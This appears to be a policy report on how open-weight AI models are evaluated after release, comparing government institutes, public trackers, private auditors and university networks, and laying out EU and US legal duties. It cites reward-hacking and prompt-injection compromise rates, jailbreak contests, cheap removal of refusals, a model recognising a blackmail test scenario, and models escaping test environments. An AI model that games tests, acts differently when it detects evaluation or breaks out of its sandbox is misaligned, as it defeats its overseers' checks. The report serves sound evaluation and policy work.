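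An audit of a version that has been replaced still matters to the people who use that version. For example, gpt-oss-120b was still being downloaded steadily six months after its release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. A downloaded file stays the same, so its test results stay valid for longer than those for a hosted model, but they can still go out of date when someone invents a better jailbreak or connects the model to new tools.

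### What carries over to the successor

How well an audit's findings apply to the next version depends on what the developer changed. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 differs from GLM-5.2 only in its later training, and noze describes the same kind of update to DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Findings about knowledge from the base model, such as knowledge of biology, probably still hold fairly well after such an update, unless the later training added material on the subject.

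Findings about a model's skill can go out of date as soon as its successor is released. GLM-5.3 was so much better at writing attacks than GLM-5.2 that anyone who judged it by July's results for GLM-5.2 would have badly underestimated it. When a successor has been trained further in the same skill, the old score is better read as a minimum.

The results on refusals carried over better to the new model. Testers still had to try it to learn this, but they could use the old findings to decide what to try first. Repeating a few tasks that GLM-5.2 had accepted takes far less time than a new audit.

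## Could a standing evaluator replace one-off collaborations?

A group can quickly repeat some of GLM-5.2's tests on GLM-5.3 only if it still has the tests and the staff to run them. A one-off collaboration forms to evaluate one model or a few, and its researchers have often moved on to other work by the time the next version is released. A standing evaluator keeps permanent staff, a budget and a set of tests, and evaluates models as they appear. Government institutes, the most established kind, account for ten of the 18 rows in the table of publication lags. The other candidates are public trackers run by companies or non-profits, accredited private auditors, and a funded network of universities.

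### CAISI and DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI picks an open-weight model, downloads the weights and publishes the scores. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The $10 million is about 37 times the estimated cost of the large evaluation of Kimi K3, but it also has to pay for the centre's other work.

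CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, combines many benchmarks into one estimate of capability. The method, which CAISI also used for GLM-5.2, estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty together, based on which tasks each model got right or wrong. It comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams, and treats models as the students and tasks as the questions.

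CAISI uses the simplest version of the theory, in which tasks differ only in difficulty. If two models attempt the same tasks, this version just ranks them by their weighted number of correct answers. It becomes useful when they attempt different tasks. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini has no score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, but the method can still place it on the same scale as the others.

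| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% | — |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Software repairs | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Science, two tests | 79% and 96% | 72% and 91% | 74% and 90% | 74% and 87% |
| Mathematics, three tests | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% | 90–93% |
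| Combined capability | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

An extra 200 points on this scale roughly triples the odds of solving a task. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. V4 Pro scores close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI estimates that V4 Pro lags leading US models by about that long. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

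Chance in the test runs can't explain that disagreement. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 460 points. If that gap corresponds to eight months of progress, the leading models gain roughly 58 points a month, and the 28-point error margin on V4 Pro's score equals about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests matters far more. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the science tests, but fell far behind on hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five subject areas and to each benchmark within an area, so the three tests where V4 Pro fell far behind get half of the total weight across the nine benchmarks in the table.

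Nobody outside CAISI, including DeepSeek, can check PortBench for mistakes, because CAISI wrote it and keeps it private. CAISI says it committed to the whole set of tests in advance rather than picking them for their results, and a dated public list would let others confirm that. Secrecy can't explain the whole gap, because V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which CAISI does not count among its held-out tests. The presentation is less fair than the method, though. CAISI put DeepSeek's favourable results next to a chart of only those tests on which V4 Pro trails the US models, and readers have to go to the full table to see the rest.

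CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of only one US model, GPT-5.4 mini, because it found no other that was neither significantly weaker on public benchmarks nor significantly more expensive per token. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the figures leave out money spent on failed attempts. It also used the developers' list prices, although other companies can host V4 Pro and set their own. DeepSeek charges more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input but only a fifth as much for repeated input, so the comparison would shift with the length of the task. The comparison favours DeepSeek's model, so it doesn't seem biased against the company, but it doesn't show buyers whether V4 Pro is good value next to GPT-5.5.

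### What national interest does to the questions

A safety institute has no obvious reason to compare prices, but the US government does, because it sees cheap Chinese models as a strategic problem. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that likens them to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which US carriers bought because it was affordable and which Congress later had to pay to remove. The report lists cost among the reasons Chinese models have spread, and its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". CAISI's main chart of V4 Pro suits this debate because it plots only US and Chinese models and shows how far behind China is. The evaluation contains no results on refusals or on hijacking by hidden instructions, which would matter more to someone about to install the model.

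All of CAISI's evaluations in the table of lags cover Chinese models. The choice need not be political, since Britain's AISI selected models by cyber capability and also ended up with Chinese ones. But a less capable American model can also have serious faults, and an institute that looks for the strongest foreign competitor won't find them.

National interest may also decide which results the public sees. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report from unnamed sources that the administration had told CAISI, the US evaluator, to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. In November the Associated Press wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Yet CAISI had published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and of GLM-5.3 in September. These accounts would be consistent if the order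 covered only American models, but neither source confirms this. If so, the government is now telling the public about the weaknesses of foreign models while publishing results on domestic ones only where they serve as baselines.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired and fired one within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Such a law would make the centre harder to close, but it would protect the reports only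 if it also specified who may withhold them.

### Gray Swan's tracker

A public tracker runs the same tests on many models and keeps the results on one website. Gray Swan, a security company founded by computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* at the start of December 2026. Within days, it had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests and run them on new releases. They keep the questions private but say they publish every result. The company pays for the public assessments itself and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch.

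The tracker's 78 reports vary in thoroughness. The tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models each, while the test of reward hacking (cheating to complete a task) covers 20. Among the newest reports, GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and two of the Gemini models have eight each. The four newest reports all cover closed models, so it is still unclear how quickly the tracker can test a new open-weight one.

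Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, says in the headline that open models fared worst, which is true of some tests. But openness explains little of the reward hacking results, because closed models appear at both ends of the list. Among closed models, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst.

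The results on hidden instructions fit the headline better. UA.News reports that open models were generally more vulnerable, and that Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, with a 94.3% probability of compromise across 15 attacks. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 2.3%. If these figures give the chance that at least one of the 15 attacks works, and if the attacks are independent, then

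chance per attack = 1 − (1 − chance over 15 attacks)^(1/15)

which gives about 17% for Nemotron and 0.16% for Argon. A model that resists five attacks out of six can therefore look almost defenceless on this measure. It is still a reasonable measure, because an attacker can send many emails. It also covers an American open-weight model, which none of the CAISI evaluations in the table of lags does.

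The tests for hidden instructions and cheating are more useful than the misuse tests to anyone choosing an open-weight model, since a determined attacker will remove the model's refusals anyway.

Gray Swan also finds new attacks through its Arena contests, in which members of the public try to break models without being told which ones they are attacking. Gray Swan counted 4,508 participants in the November 2026 contest, of whom 1,179 broke at least one model. The participants sent 5.7 million messages in total and succeeded 157,308 times. A university group would struggle to recruit that many attackers for one paper.

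The weak point is that Gray Swan also seeks business from the developers its tracker ranks. *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises its pre-release testing to them. Gray Swan's *Latest News* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform, and says that leading AI companies helped to provide a $300,000 prize pool. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places on reward hacking. This need not be favouritism, since companies that pay for more testing may also build better models. The non-profit FAR.AI provides some outside support for that reading. It tested four hosted models in July, and *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a similar order. It found no universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject) in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448 in Grok 4.5. FAR.AI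 measured resistance to misuse rather than cheating, so the agreement is only suggestive.

Nvidia's role is harder to judge. Gray Swan developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it also ranks. Nvidia has not visibly benefited so far. Its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last on hidden instructions and was the easiest model to break in the November contest. On 2 December, however, a result for the same model appeared on the tracker with the label "Gray Swan Cygnet", and Cygnet is a Gray Swan product. If the label means that this version carries Gray Swan's own protection, the tracker also serves as an advertisement for a remedy to the faults it reports.

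A developer can influence a safety ranking by helping to decide which risks it covers. *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that a second tracker, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, has adopted a list of risk categories that Nvidia and Microsoft wrote. Nvidia has published the accompanying test suite, which lets outsiders look for gaps in it but also lets developers train their models on it.

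### Accredited private auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose auditors that would examine whole companies, whereas trackers test models. The auditors would be private organisations, some of them non-profits, usually paid by the company they audit. They would review each company in depth at intervals, do extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring in between. The company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a shortened one. An accreditation programme would certify auditors, and a separate body could withdraw their certification, much as a US board oversees the accountants who audit listed companies.

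Each report would state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence the audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor does | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mostly judges a particular system | The best current practice, recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
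| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception that would change the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

The proposal covers models up to a year behind the best. On CAISI's estimate, V4 Pro would qualify with four months to spare.

An auditor can test an open-weight model without the developer's help. But the auditor can't learn from the weights what the developer's own tests found, who approved the release, whether staff objected, or anything about more capable models that the company uses only internally. An evaluation of the weights, however good, cannot reach AAL-2 unless the developer opens its records.

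A developer that gives its model away may see little reason to pay for such an audit. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government buyers will provide an incentive. That could work for a developer that sells its own hosted service, but less well when a different company hosts the weights and signs the government contract.

Paying auditors also creates a conflict of interest, and the field's rules on this are weak. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent testing. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that it leaves large gaps. Its checklist covers only evaluators who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, so it misses people who left the company last month or have a job offer from it. A scientific journal such as *PNAS*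 asks authors about the previous four years. In one case he cites, an evaluator in a METR assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, yet the checklist entry that nobody worked for both was still correct. His source is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR apparently revealed the talks even though the checklist didn't require it.

He also criticises AEF-1 for letting donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and for not addressing evaluators who soften their findings to get invited back. Open weights remove the need for a return invitation, but not the pressure from job offers or donors. Brundage and colleagues would go further than AEF-1 by requiring disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Their contributors include staff of METR and SaferAI, which would probably get more work if audits became routine.

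Demand for outside evaluators of closed models is growing. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with them, amid doubts about the science and the field's independence. Some testers had only days instead of weeks to examine a model before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Developers can't impose such a deadline on evaluators who already have the weights.

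### A network of universities

The fourth option would bring together university groups that now work separately. Each group would write tests in its own field, and a small central staff would run them on new models, using shared computing and one format for the results. The funder would pay for several years without specifying in advance which models to test.

Researchers have already built some parts of a standing evaluator. EvalEval has the common format, and Princeton's HAL project had the software before it stopped testing new models. What's missing is lasting money. Canary, a joint programme run by RAND and METR, shows that donors will provide it for evaluation. Its support comes from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative housed at TED. RAND's *Canary* describes the programme's purpose as developing ways to test models before release and sharing the results. Canary is not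 a university network, and testing unreleased models depends on their developers, but its methods could also be useful after a release.

The earlier budget for a large evaluation gives a rough idea of what a network would cost. Suppose it tests ten models a year and employs six people for 1,800 hours each:

staff: 6 × 1,800 hours × $100 = $1.08 million
computing: 10 × $158,650 = $1.59 million
expert review: 10 × $15,000 = $0.15 million
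total = about $2.8 million a year

This is a little over a quarter of CAISI's budget. It excludes the cost of writing new tests, which the member universities would have to cover, and the cost of any trials with human participants. At the current pace of releases, testing ten models a year would cover the major open-weight models in most years.

The network would not depend on developers for income, and its researchers could publish results that embarrass a government. But the researchers would still need closed models as baselines, and many of their students would hope to work for the companies being tested. Academics advance more by developing new methods than by repeating tests, so the central staff would need jobs that don't depend on publishing papers.

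### The models compared

The entries for private auditors and the university network are expectations, because nobody has yet run either at scale. There is also little evidence on one-off collaborations, because few report when they started work.

| | Government institute | Public tracker | Private auditor | University network | One-off collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | From before release to more than 100 days after | Possibly days, but too new to judge | Set by contract | Weeks, with permanent staff | Often months |
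| Depth | Strong on cyberattacks, uneven elsewhere | Fixed tests with many attacks | Deepest on the company itself | Depends on the members | Can be very deep on one question |
| Breadth | A few leading models | Dozens of models | Only willing developers | Perhaps ten models a year | One model to several dozen |
| Main threat to independence | Politics | Customers and sponsors | The company that pays | Donors and future employers | Members' other ties |
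| New methods | Some | A steady supply of new attacks | Few, because accreditation favours uniform tests | Many | Many |
| What keeps the money coming | Political support | Sales or donations | Demand for audits | A long grant | Nothing after the project |

The choice depends on what the reader wants to know. A company comparing 20 models for an email assistant needs a tracker. A minister who wants to know whether criminals can now download a capable hacking model needs an institute that can run long attacks on its own servers. Neither would learn much from a six-month audit of the developer, although an investor in the developer might.

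No single body does well on independence, because each depends on a funder. The best protection is for several bodies with different funders to test the same model. If CAISI exaggerated the dangers of a Chinese model for political reasons, Gray Swan and the Japanese institute would have no reason to do the same. This works only if they remain separate. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a paper that CAISI wrote with Gray Swan, UK AISI and several AI companies. Sharing contest data is sensible, since few could collect so much alone, but evaluators who use the same attacks will also miss the same faults.

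### What permanence fixes

A permanent body can keep servers, access agreements and expert reviewers ready for the next model, while a new group has to arrange them from scratch.

It can also spread the cost over many models:

cost per model = reusable cost ÷ number of models + cost of each new test

Suppose the baselines and half of the staff work in the $270,000 budget can be reused. The evaluator would then pay $146,600 once and about $123,000 again for each model. Over five models, that comes to about $152,000 each, 44% less than a group that tests one model and disbands would pay. The saving shrinks if a company changes its hosted baseline and the evaluator has to test it again.

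Repeating the same test matters even more than the money. CAISI could compare V4 Pro with older models because it controlled the token limits and agent software across all its benchmarks. A new group can't give last year's hosted models the same test if their companies have withdrawn them.

### What permanence leaves unsolved

Old tests wear out even when nobody leaks them. V4 Pro got 96% to 97% on CAISI's three mathematics tests, and every model in the table got at least 90%. In CAISI's method, the information that a task gives about a model's ability is proportional to

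p × (1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of solving it. The value is 0.25 for a task with an even chance and 0.038 for one with a 96% chance, so the easy task gives less than a sixth as much information. CAISI gives mathematics the same weight as hacking, although the mathematics tests can hardly tell these models apart any more. A standing evaluator has to keep replacing tests, and each replacement weakens the comparison with older models.

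A standing evaluator also needs people who look past the final score. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of agents, told the Associated Press that a test might check only whether an agent booked the right flight and miss a huge mistake it made along the way. Expertise also improves automated attacks. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts against each model. The 500 guided attacks found six times as many universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 13 times as many in Gemini 3.1 Pro. An institute that kept its software but lost its best people would still produce scores every month, and might not notice that they had become less meaningful.

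A standing evaluator would help little with trials that involve people. It could shorten the preparation that Hong and colleagues needed, but not the weeks in the laboratory. Each trial would also need new volunteers, because previous participants would no longer be novices.

Models can also come to recognise the tests, as Kimi K3 did with Anthropic's blackmail scenario. An evaluator can run open-weight models on its own servers, but to test a closed model for comparison, it has to send its private questions to Anthropic or OpenAI, unless the companies agree to special arrangements.

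Funders can capture a permanent institute more easily than a temporary collaboration, because its staff have more reason to avoid awkward questions. If they annoy a sponsor, the institute can lose its director, its access to baselines and all its jobs, whereas a collaboration loses its next project. Getting the budget from several sources would help, as would a rule that results are published by a fixed date, whatever the findings. Such a rule would have mattered for DeepSeek R1, if the Just Security account of that delay is right.

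### Dividing the work

Standing evaluators are best placed to run the tests people need in the first month after release. They could run the same tests of hacking, hijacking and dangerous knowledge on each leading open-weight model, and repeat them on a copy with the refusals removed. They already have most of what they need to do this. They most often leave out the modified copy, though removing a model's refusals takes few resources compared with the rest of a large evaluation.

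Collaborations are better suited to questions that nobody knows how to test yet, such as how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, or whether it behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. A temporary group can bring together a virologist, a statistician and a security researcher for a year, which an institute with ten million dollars can't do for every new question. If the method works, a standing evaluator can run it on later models. A trial like that of Hong and colleagues needs repeating only every year or two.

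One-off collaborations can already draw on standing resources. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models, in what OpenAI called a first-of-its-kind exercise. Both companies were well funded and could start with existing tests and paid staff. Even so, they didn't publish the results until August, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.

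Collaborations should also check the standing evaluators. Replication is most valuable for a result that many people rely on and only one body can produce, such as the PortBench score used in estimating V4 Pro's eight-month lag. CAISI could let two university teams run PortBench and publish whatever they find, provided they agree to keep the questions secret. This would slightly reduce secrecy but provide an independent answer to the main criticism of CAISI's method. The teams would need only weeks of work and V4 Pro's weights, which DeepSeek can't withdraw or change.

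## Can the law require these audits?

Anyone may test a published model, but only a law can make its developer arrange outside tests, open its records or hold back the weights. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring this of developers of open-weight models. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, evaluate a model itself and ask the developer to withdraw it, although by mid-October 2026 the Commission was known only to have requested information. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, but these check whether a company follows its own safety rules, and the auditor doesn't have to test any model.

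### What the EU asks of developers

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* includes any model that took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, images or video. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, so Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had to comply from release. Models already on the EU market by that date, such as DeepSeek's original R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

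The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four basic duties. A developer must document the model for regulators, including how it tested the model and what it found. It must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. The EU AI Act waives the first two duties for open-source models, so the developer of an ordinary open model doesn't have to keep test results ready for a regulator.

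To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and details of its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model freely. According to the FAQ, the licence must also not involve monetisation. Kimi K3 may not meet this condition, because its licence requires some hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

The waiver also ends where a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale danger from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk above 10^25 training operations, and the Commission can also designate less heavily trained models. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training gives

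training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would cross the threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens, a plausible amount for such a large model. Moonshot could still argue that K3 is less capable than the presumption implies, and the Commission would decide.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including trying to make them fail. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The article leaves the testing to the developer and does not require outsiders to take part.

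The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. Its safety chapter calls for developers of systemic-risk models to use independent external evaluators as well as their own testers, with some exceptions. Signing is voluntary. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. A developer that hasn't signed must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, and could argue that its internal tests are good enough. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges the difficulty of monitoring open models after release and emphasizes safeguards and documentation before release.

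A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold or learning that a model will reach it. Since developers plan their training runs, the Commission could hear about a model well before the public does. But the developer does not need approval before publishing the weights.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. A formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt a systemic-risk investigation.

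*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission conducts such an evaluation. The Commission can ask for the weights, the servers that host the model and any access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer stop logging what the evaluators do. If it appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. That is stricter than the AEF-1 checklist, which covers only who works for the developer at the time. The regulation sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation.

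These access rights matter most for closed models. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos without getting access to the model. For an open-weight model, the Commission needs these rights only to get what the developer did not publish, such as test records.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a model's risk if an evaluation raises serious concern. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer doesn't comply, Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

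In an emergency, the Commission can act faster by temporarily blocking a model from the market. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, so it could not use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had met every duty. The power might still be useful when a developer offers a model as a hosted service before releasing its weights. For example, if Kimi K3's hosted service was open to Europeans, the model had been on the EU market for 11 days when its weights came out.

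It is less clear whether the Act applies before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* describes a dispute about the summer's incidents, in which models broke out of their test environments. The Act generally exempts research and testing before market entry, so experts doubt that it covers these cases. A Commission official argued that the Act can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market. The same exemption could make it hard for the Commission to demand an evaluation of an open-weight model that nobody outside the company has used.

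### Has the Commission used them on an open model?

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set was about safety, including independent external evaluations, and went to undisclosed companies. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

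Arab48 reports that unnamed Chinese companies also received requests. It says more than 30 companies replied about safety and security, whereas Mondaq links that number to training data and copyright. If Mondaq is right, the Chinese companies may not have had to answer any questions about safety testing. Neither reports a fine or a finding that anyone broke the rules.

EU bodies have tested Chinese open-weight models outside the Article 92 procedure. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says that the Commission's Joint Research Centre was running such models on its own secure servers, without negotiating special access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also testing several. A Commission spokesman described the centre's work as a comparative scientific analysis. The developers therefore have no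 legal duty to respond to the results, though they might after an Article 92 evaluation.

### US states: auditing the company

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 7 July 2026. The law requires "an independent audit of compliance", as quoted by DLA Piper (2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, this requirement applies to frontier model developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

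The audit checks a company against its own published framework for catastrophic risks. Illinois auditors must also judge whether the company's internal controls work and whether they have material gaps, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* says the framework must cover third-party evaluations. An auditor can therefore check whether a company kept a promise to let outsiders test every open-weight model with its refusals removed, but a company that promised less could pass without any outsider having tested its model.

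Developers in Illinois must also publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments and say how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no third-party evaluators may say so. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of that revenue.

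California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require similar frameworks and reports but no audits. Advocates wanted both laws to require audits, but neither does, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

Two other California bills could have made good auditors easier to find, but neither would have forced the developer of an open-weight model to hire one. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, with some legal protection for developers who chose certification. AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors. In July 2026, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) still described Illinois as the first state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers.

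The state laws may not cover the leading Chinese models. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois closely follows California's thresholds. By the same rule of thumb, Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to cross this threshold, ten times as many as for the EU's.

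### Washington and Beijing

The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. Several of these companies publish open-weight models, but no Chinese company signed. The House bill to establish CAISI in law would strengthen a body that tests open-weight models, but it would not require developers to have them tested.

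China's main rules for generative AI date from 2023 and apply to open and closed models. They require a security assessment for services offered to the public that could influence opinion. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that the rules dealt mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with testing for unexpected behaviour in advanced models. The rules govern services offered to the public in China, so a developer's duties depend more on whether it runs a chatbot there than on whether it publishes weights. Özcan and colleagues also say Beijing might restrict open releases to protect national interests. Such restrictions could keep some weights private, but they would not give outsiders any test results.

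The table compares the rules that could lead to outside scrutiny.

| Rule | Applies from | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55 | August 2025 | The developer | The model |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025, if signed | The developer and outside evaluators | The model |
| EU Article 92 | August 2026 | The Commission or its experts | The model |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2028 | An independent auditor | The company |
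| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 2026 and 2027 | No required outside auditor | — |
| White House accord | September 2026, voluntary | An outside auditor | The company |

### A Chinese model on a European server

In October 2026, the German search engine Ecosia said it was replacing Mistral's models with open ones, including Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Observator News' *UE testează modele chinezești de inteligență artificială* reports the company's claim that the switch roughly halved its costs and improved its service. Suppose a company like Ecosia downloads a systemic-risk model from a Chinese developer and uses it unchanged to run a chatbot on its own servers.

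The Chinese developer is the model's "provider" under the Act, even if it has no office in Europe. The FAQ counts a download as placing a model on the EU market, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a free model also counts if the developer supplies it as part of a commercial activity. The European company is responsible for the chatbot, but it doesn't take over the duty to evaluate the model.

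| | Main duties | Owed to | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents | The Commission | The Commission |
| | Explain the model's abilities and limits | The European company | The Commission |
| European company | Tell people that they are talking to a machine | Its users | National authorities |
| Someone who cheaply removes the refusals | None as a provider of the model | — | Nobody under these rules |

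The developer could change this by excluding the EU in its licence. If the European company built the model into its product anyway, it would become the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Even if it were a start-up many times smaller than the developer, it would then have to evaluate the model without having seen its training records. That could easily cost more than the $270,000 estimated earlier for a large evaluation.

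Enforcement against the Chinese developer depends on whether it does business in Europe. The developer of a systemic-risk model must appoint a representative in the EU, and having European customers gives it a reason to cooperate, but a developer with no customers, staff or money in Europe could ignore a fine. Article 93 also covers only requests to providers, so it does not clearly allow the Commission to make the European company delete its copy.

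Modified versions are even harder to regulate. The FAQ says that someone who retrains a model becomes a provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model at the 10^25 threshold, this is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If an Nvidia H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the retraining would take 2.3 million processor hours and cost about $4.6 million at Hyperstack's rate of $2 an hour. Removing the model's refusals costs a few hundred dollars. The rule exempts thousands of people who adapt models for harmless purposes, but it also exempts people who remove refusals, which is the cheapest way to make a model dangerous.

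Even if a recall order succeeded in getting an open-weight model withdrawn, existing copies would stay in circulation. This happened with ARTEX, a public AI tool for finding weaknesses in computer systems. Its original download page disappeared in October after reports of misuse, but other people's copies remained available. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) describes an attack that the Commission detected on 22 October, and Politico reported that the attackers used ARTEX.

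### Should release depend on a test?

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that more capable models should face stricter conditions before release. In the future, developers might give some weights only to verified users with an approved purpose. For now, each company sets its own rules, so one can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially posing a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek freely published an updated R1 that had a higher combined benchmark score. General benchmarks don't measure those risks, so the higher score doesn't prove that R1 was more dangerous, and DeepSeek had published no comparable assessment that could settle the question.

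They also criticise how OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss. OpenAI compared the model's dangers with those of existing models, which they call a moving target. Suppose that every new model may help attackers 5% more than the best one already available. After ten releases the increase is

1.05^10 − 1 ≈ 63%

even though no single release added much. OpenAI's approach still has some logic, because withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can download one that is nearly as good.

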